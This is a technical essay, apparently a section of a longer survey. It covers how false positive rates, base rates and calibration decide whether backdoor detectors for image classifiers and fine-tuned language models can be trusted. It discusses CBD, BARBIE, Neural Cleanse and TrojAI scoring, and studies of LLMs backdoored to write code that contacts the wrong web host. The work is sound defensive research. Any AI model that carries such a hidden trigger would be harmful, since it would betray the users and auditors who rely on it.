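The formula also applies to reference models. The BARBIE comparison limits false alarms to fewer than 5% of 60 clean models, or at most two, so the threshold can be as low as the third-highest score. The expected false-alarm rate on new clean models is then 3/61, or 4.9%, which is close to most of the averages in the table.

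Some thresholds are weak. The threshold for Qwen, one of the language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, is based on a single clean model, so a new clean model trained with the same recipe has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring above it.

Users can usually collect clean inputs easily and calibrate a detector on them, but this controls only the false-alarm rate per input. Judging a whole model requires reference models. Xiang and colleagues, who developed the detector CBD, share the STRIP team's objection that a user with good reference models would not need the suspect model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues instead consider the operator of a model-sharing platform, who can obtain clean models from trusted suppliers and has many uploads to check.

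Even such an operator may include a backdoored reference model by mistake. When 5% or 10% of the reference models had backdoors and the team first removed outliers, BARBIE's false positive rate rose to as much as about 7% and its detection rate fell to as low as 77%.

### Conformal calibration in CBD

Accurate clean models are scarce, so CBD trains less accurate ones. It relies on conformal prediction, a general method that uses the ranking argument to limit errors.

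To score a model, CBD takes one correctly classified image per class and makes 1,024 noisy copies of each image. It records the share of copies that the model puts in each class, averages these shares over all the images, and takes the largest average as the score. In a clean model with four classes, the noisy copies mostly stay in their own class, so the score is close to 1/4. A small trigger that works reliably tends to enlarge the target class's region around every image, which raises the score.

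The user then trains *N* shadow models of the same design on a small set of clean images and scores them too. In the basic version, the suspect model gets the value

*p* = (number of shadow models that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

CBD raises an alarm if *p* is at most 0.05, which with 100 shadow models means that no more than five of them score as high as the suspect. If a clean suspect is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 models, the chance of a false alarm is 6/101, or 5.9%, and it approaches 5% as the number of shadow models grows. An unlucky set of 100 can give a higher rate, but the rate will be below about 10% with 95% probability.

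The limit holds as long as clean suspects don't tend to score higher than the shadow models, which is a weaker condition than equal ranking. Xiang and colleagues expect clean suspects to meet this condition because suppliers train on more data than the user has for shadow models, and their own clean models met it on all four datasets.

The same difference makes CBD too cautious, because a few shadow models with very high scores push the threshold up. The user can treat a share β of the highest scores as outliers and drop them, but this loosens the limit on the false positive rate. For many shadow models, it becomes

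0.05 + 0.95 × β

| Share of scores dropped | Limit | Traffic signs flagged | SVHN flagged | CIFAR-10 flagged | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 20% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

The "flagged" columns give the share of clean models that CBD flagged. Dropping a fifth of the scores helped CBD find more backdoors, but the 5% in its setting no longer reflected its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10. In the same comparison, Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of the clean models for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 and 40% of those for SVHN.

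CBD also guarantees that it will detect certain backdoors. An alarm is certain if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the images, σ is the strength of the noise and *s* is the score at which CBD raises an alarm. π is the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that the model still assigns to the target class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee thus covers small triggers that still work under noise. Raising *s* prevents false alarms but makes the right-hand side smaller, so the guarantee covers fewer triggers. For random triggers of limited size, it covered up to 98% of attacks on traffic signs and 40% on TinyImageNet.

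The limit on false alarms fails when a supplier's training recipe gives clean models higher scores than the shadow models. Suppose the shadow scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 5%. If the supplier's recipe raises the scores of clean models by one standard deviation, 26% of those models will be flagged, and if it raises them by two, 64% will be. The user can't recognise the problem from the suspect model's score, because a backdoor also produces a high score.

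Xiang and colleagues tested whether class imbalance affects CBD's scores on clean models. They trained 20 clean SVHN models on balanced data and 20 with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average scores were 0.445 and 0.429, so the imbalance made no clear difference. Results for MNTD and fine-tuned language models show that training time and learning rate can affect other detectors, and a CBD user would have to test both separately.

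### How many clean models a claim needs

The limit of about 45% for the five clean models in the original Neural Cleanse test comes from a calculation that works for any number *n* of models. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, this is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact limits are as follows:

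| Clean models tested, none flagged | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Claiming a 1% false positive rate therefore requires testing about 300 clean models if none raises an alarm, about 475 if one does, and about 630 if two do. These models need to be separate from those used to set the threshold, because the detector is already fitted to those.

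By this standard, zero alarms on six rescaled language models are very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. BARBIE's rate of 0.29% on traffic signs also looks more precise than it is, because it corresponds to about two alarms in five rounds of testing on roughly 140 clean models. The rounds drew on the same 200 models, so repeating them adds little evidence. Even zero alarms on 140 models would support only a claim that the rate is below about 2%.

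Training hundreds of clean models takes a long time. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* reports that fully training a ResNet-50 takes about an hour, so training 300 would take twelve and a half days on one machine. MNTD's 4,096 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took only 14 hours because the code stops their training early and gives them little data. The clean shadow models averaged 39% accuracy, compared with more than 90% for public models, so they are poor substitutes for testing false alarms.

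The 300 models must also resemble the ones the detector will later examine. If all 300 come from one training recipe, the 1% limit applies only to that recipe. With 30 models from each of ten recipes and no alarms, the limit is 1% for an even mixture of the ten, but about 10% for any single recipe.

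## Why the false positive rate decides whether an alarm can be trusted

If backdoors are rare, even a detector with a false positive rate of 1% raises far more false alarms than correct ones, so it makes sense to test hundreds of clean models to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Precision and the base rate

A user who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the detector's precision, and it depends on the detection rate *d*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of models that had backdoors before any test. Bayes' rule combines the three:

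precision = *b* · *d* / (*b* · *d* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models and 10 of them have backdoors, an assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.9% | 95% | 9.5 | 2,088 | 0.45% |
| 20.9% | 100% | 10 | 2,088 | 0.48% |
| 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
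| 0.01% | 95% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

The first row uses the false positive rate of Neural Cleanse on public CIFAR-10 models. Perfect detection would hardly improve precision, because it would add only half a correct alarm on average. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more because it applies to the 9,990 clean models.

An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by *d* / *f*. In the first row this factor is 4.5, so the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 220. An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false positive rate is at least slightly lower than the base rate.

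A model that passes the test is very probably clean, but it was very probably clean before the test too. In the first row, passing lowers the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.006%.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

The argument is older than research on backdoors. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

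Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. If the detector catches all of them and wrongly flags 1 ordinary record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers this share only to 58%. With 100 false alarms a day, however, only about 2% of alarms are correct, and Axelsson expects everyone to stop caring about them.

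Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits the performance of an intrusion detector, and doubts that real detectors can reach a rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions. The base rate in this example is an assumption. Axelsson calls it subjective and wants future work to replace it with measurements.

### How common backdoored models are

No reliable figure exists for the share of public models with backdoors in their weights. The available counts cover a different threat, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model file and the code runs when someone loads or uses the model.

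In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models from three repositories and found 41 with malicious code, or about 1 in 3,500. All 41 were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They cite an earlier scan that found 91 among more than 705,000 models, about 1 in 7,700. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 among 77,974 Hugging Face models, about 1 in 3,400, and the team confirmed each one by hand.

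According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models and flagged 51,700 of them, or up to 1.3%, as unsafe or suspicious. That is over 40 times the share of confirmed cases in the two 2026 scans, so many of these flags may be false alarms.

Backdoors in weights could be rarer than malicious code, because planting one requires changing the model itself, or they could be more common but unnoticed. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* presents model tampering as having already happened in the wild, but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. If backdoors were as common as malicious code, at 1 in 3,500, an alarm from a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct 2.6% of the time instead of 8.7%.

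Running a detector on a whole repository would not show whether any of its models had backdoors. With a false positive rate of exactly 1%, 10,000 models would produce about 109 alarms if ten had backdoors and 100 if none did. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about ten. Somebody would have to investigate every alarm with a method that gives a definite answer.

### A million inputs a day

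Input filters such as STRIP have the same problem on a larger scale. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million clean inputs a day rejects 10,000 of them. If attackers also send ten triggered inputs and the filter catches them all, 0.1% of its alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000, the rate that Axelsson considered hard to reach.

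The attacker also influences the base rate, because somebody who needs the backdoor only once can send a single triggered input.

The effect of wrongly rejecting a picture depends on the service. A photo app can ask the user for another one. But at a 1% false positive rate, a car whose camera takes 30 pictures a second would have a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average, and it couldn't stop for each one.

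### What a false alarm costs

When Neural Cleanse raises an alarm, the first step is usually for a person to inspect the mask. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* reports how long similar work takes with a detector that monitors what a model file does to the computer. An experienced analyst needs between ten minutes and three hours to check an action that is new to the detector. If checking a mask took as long, checking the 2,097 alarms in the first row of the table would take between 350 and 6,300 hours and uncover nine or ten backdoors.

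A user who skips the inspection may lose some accuracy by repairing a model that has no backdoor, or may discard the model and accuse the supplier. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studies a situation where such an accusation could arise. A company receives a fine-tuned language model from a supplier and wants to know whether it does anything the company didn't ask for. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a one-page list of the words that the change affects most. Another language model reads the page and gives a verdict.

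The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 models whose backdoor made them write code that contacts the wrong web host. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). If 1 in 1,000 delivered models had such a backdoor, fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct.

These false alarms were also specific. The reviewing model usually reported that an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", had replaced part of a web address. A supplier would have to disprove that claim, and a second review might not help. When Bulut had the seven clean models reviewed again under a brief that allowed one kind of change, five triggered another false alarm.

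Frequent false alarms also make people ignore correct ones. The security company JFrog (2025) examined all models on Hugging Face that scanners had marked "unsafe" because of code in pickle, a common Python file format, and found that more than 96% were false positives. Over 28,000 models had the weaker label "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month, and JFrog writes that users ignore that label. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in these figures. But Ali and Case similarly report that 84% of the models flagged by a research method for finding malicious code were harmless.

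A vague warning can be as useless as a wrong one. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 language models. The scanner rated four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The false positive rate is 100% if "suspicious" counts as an alarm and zero if it doesn't, but in the second case the scanner missed one of the five backdoored models.

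Attackers can exploit this fatigue. Axelsson mentions old advice to get around burglar alarms during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

### A cheap test followed by an expensive one

A second test can remove many false alarms, and it only needs to run on the models the first test flags. Suppose the first test takes 13 milliseconds per model, about as long as HTell, and has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%. The second takes 802 seconds, the time Zhang and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse, and has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. These error rates are invented, and the second test's are much better than those Neural Cleanse achieves.

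| | Backdoored models under suspicion | Clean models under suspicion | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the first test | 9.9 | 200 | 4.7% |
| After the second test | 9.4 | 2 | 82% |

The first test takes about two minutes to check all 10,000 models, and the second takes 47 hours to check the 210 that remain. Running the second test on every model would take 93 days and give a precision of only 8.7%. Combining the tests lowers the detection rate slightly, to 94%, because a backdoor has to set off both.

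The calculation assumes the tests make independent errors, meaning a clean model flagged by the first is no more likely than other clean models to be flagged by the second. Natural triggers can easily violate this assumption. If one in five of the 200 clean models has a natural trigger that the second test always flags, about 42 false alarms remain instead of two, and precision drops to 18%.

Two detectors that use the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, as Bulut's results show. The language model and a simple script read the same pages, with the script looking for new words in web addresses. Of 960 clean models, the script flagged 61 and the language model flagged 12. If their errors had been independent, the script would have flagged about one of those 12, but it flagged eight.

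A second test should therefore examine something different from the first. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that can identify a candidate trigger from the weights. The user can then try that candidate on the running model. This rules out candidates that have no effect, but a natural trigger would still pass.

Scanners for malicious code already work in two stages. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page notes that code in a model file is not always malicious. The scanner in JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* first finds models that run code when they load, then analyses that code to separate real threats from false positives.

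### When a high false positive rate is worth bearing

Missing a backdoor can be a worse error than raising a false alarm. JFrog complains about false alarms but considers missed threats an even bigger concern, because the victims don't know they have been attacked. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a network against intruders. Attackers who have poisoned its training data can reliably get past it by adding a trigger to their traffic. The operator of such a system might be willing to inspect several clean models to avoid using one with a backdoor.

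A high base rate also makes alarms more credible. Suppose a supplier is already under suspicion and the user thinks its model has a 20% chance of containing a backdoor. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20.9%, an alarm raises that chance to 53%. The same alarm about a random model from the repository would be correct 0.45% of the time.

Users can weigh the two errors by estimating what each costs. If a missed backdoor costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, the expected cost per model is

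*b* · (1 − *d*) · *M* + (1 − *b*) · *f* · *A*

The best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest. Consider an invented detector with three settings:

- **Strict:** detects 60% of backdoors and flags 0.1% of clean models.
- **Medium:** detects 80% and flags 1%.
- **Loose:** detects 95% and flags 20%.

If a false alarm costs $1,000, the expected costs per model are as follows:

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | No detector | Strict | Medium | Loose |
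|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | **$5** | $12 | $200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $41 | **$30** | $205 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,000 | $4,001 | $2,010 | **$700** |
| 1 in 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $8,001 | $4,008 | **$1,160** |

The loose setting is best when a miss is catastrophic or the base rate is high. In the first two rows, it is worse than having no detector. In the last row, investigating every model without running the detector would be even cheaper, at $800 per model, provided that the investigation is always right.

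Loosening the threshold is worthwhile as long as

extra detection / extra false positives > (1 − *b*) · *A* / (*b* · *M*)

In the second row, the right-hand side is about 10. Moving from strict to medium adds 20 percentage points of detection and 0.9 points of false positives, a ratio of 22, which is above 10. Moving from medium to loose adds 15 points of detection and 19 points of false positives, a ratio of 0.8, which is below 10, so the user should stop at medium.

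A user can only guess the base rate, but a rough guess may be enough. The medium setting is best for any base rate between about 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 80, given the costs in the second row.

A stricter threshold lowers detection more for some detectors than for others. *MM-BD* (2022) reports only a moderate drop in detection for its own method, whereas Neural Cleanse missed 30–40% of ordinary backdoors on MobileNet when Tian and colleagues limited its false alarms to 10%.

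Users may also have choices besides acting on an alarm or ignoring it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

### Test sets that are half backdoored

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which half the models have backdoors. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for example, uses a set of 100 TrojAI models, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. On a set like this, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20.9% classifies 87% of models correctly, and 82% of its alarms are correct. When only 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, 0.45% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

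Accuracy would not be a helpful measure on a realistic collection of models. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

The precision of a malicious-code scanner can fall sharply when few of the models it scans are malicious. In a test in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, the scanner ModelScan flagged 54 of 59 malicious models and 35 of 275 harmless ones, so 61% of its alarms were correct. If its error rates stayed the same and malicious models were as rare as the researchers found them to be on Hugging Face, only 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. The real figure could be higher if ordinary models on Hugging Face set off alarms less often than the harmless models in the test.

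### The metrics that TrojAI used

The TrojAI programme required detectors to give the probability *p* that each model had a backdoor, instead of a yes or no. At first, it scored them mainly by cross-entropy, where the penalty is −ln *p* for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. A detector that always answers 50% gets an average penalty of ln 2, or 0.693. According to *TOP* (2021), the programme's goal was half of that, about 0.347.

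Cross-entropy loss rises steeply as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Assigning a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor gives a loss of 2.3, while assigning it 100% gives an infinite loss, even though both answers lead to the same wrong verdict. Reese and colleagues write that early detectors often put models on the correct side of 50%, but that their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent much time adjusting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

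The programme therefore switched to AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank backdoored and clean models. Reese and colleagues consider it a better summary of how well a detector separates the two. The public leaderboard also showed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label.

The two main metrics, AUC and cross-entropy, can lead to different conclusions about a detector. One TrojAI team trained a detector on simple statistics of the weights, such as their mean and spread. Its AUC was 0.95 both in a round with text models and in a round with game-playing agents, but its cross-entropy was 0.09 in the first and 0.23 in the second. In a round with malware classifiers, its AUC of 0.72 was better than guessing, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than always answering 50%.

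Even well-calibrated probabilities need correction when the base rate changes. If a detector is calibrated on a set that is half backdoored, an output of 95% corresponds to a probability of 1.9% when the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

The programme scored methods that repair models by their fidelity, which is the share of the trigger's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy that remains. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A clean model has no planted trigger to remove, so fidelity cannot measure the harm of a needless repair. The leaderboard listed accuracy on clean models separately.

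### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUC averages the detection rate over all possible false positive rates from 0% to 100%, most of which no user would accept. The range below 1% contributes at most a hundredth of the total. Two invented detectors with the same AUC of 0.95 show what this can hide:

| | Detection at a 0.1% false positive rate | At 1% | At 10% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
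| Detector A | 90% | 90% | 91% | 0.95 |
| Detector B | 1% | 10% | 100% | 0.95 |

Detector A is useful for screening a large repository. Detector B would miss nearly all the backdoors at any false positive rate low enough for such screening, but it is better for a user who can tolerate a 10% false positive rate.

AUC also ignores how the user sets the threshold. Bulut fixed all thresholds on separate models before the test. The table compares the language model with the script that looks for new words in web addresses, and with a statistical combination of two script scores:

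| Method | AUC | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.968 | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 3.7% |
| Web-address script | 0.929 | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | 1.0% |
| Combined scripts | 0.919 | 33 of 47 | 1 of 320 | 18% |

The combined scripts have the lowest AUC and the highest precision, but they raised only one false alarm, which is too few to measure precision well. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. When Bulut adjusted the thresholds so that neither script method flagged more clean models than the language model did, the web-address script found 36 backdoors and the combined scripts found 37. Comparing detectors at the same low false positive rate shows the quality of their scores without the effect of the original thresholds.

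*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) defends AUC as a metric. It also reports the false positive rate at a 95% detection rate, but argues that users can't set a threshold that detects exactly 95% of poisoned samples. This is a good objection to fixing the detection rate, which would require examples of the attack, but users can fix the false positive rate with only clean examples, which they can often get.

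Even a fixed false positive rate has to be measured on enough clean models to be trusted. Bulut cites an AI agent that audits fine-tuned language models. With its threshold set to give 1% false positives, it raised an alarm in 56.2% of its audits of harmful models. But the 1% was measured through repeated audits of only five harmless models, so the rate might be far higher on a sixth.
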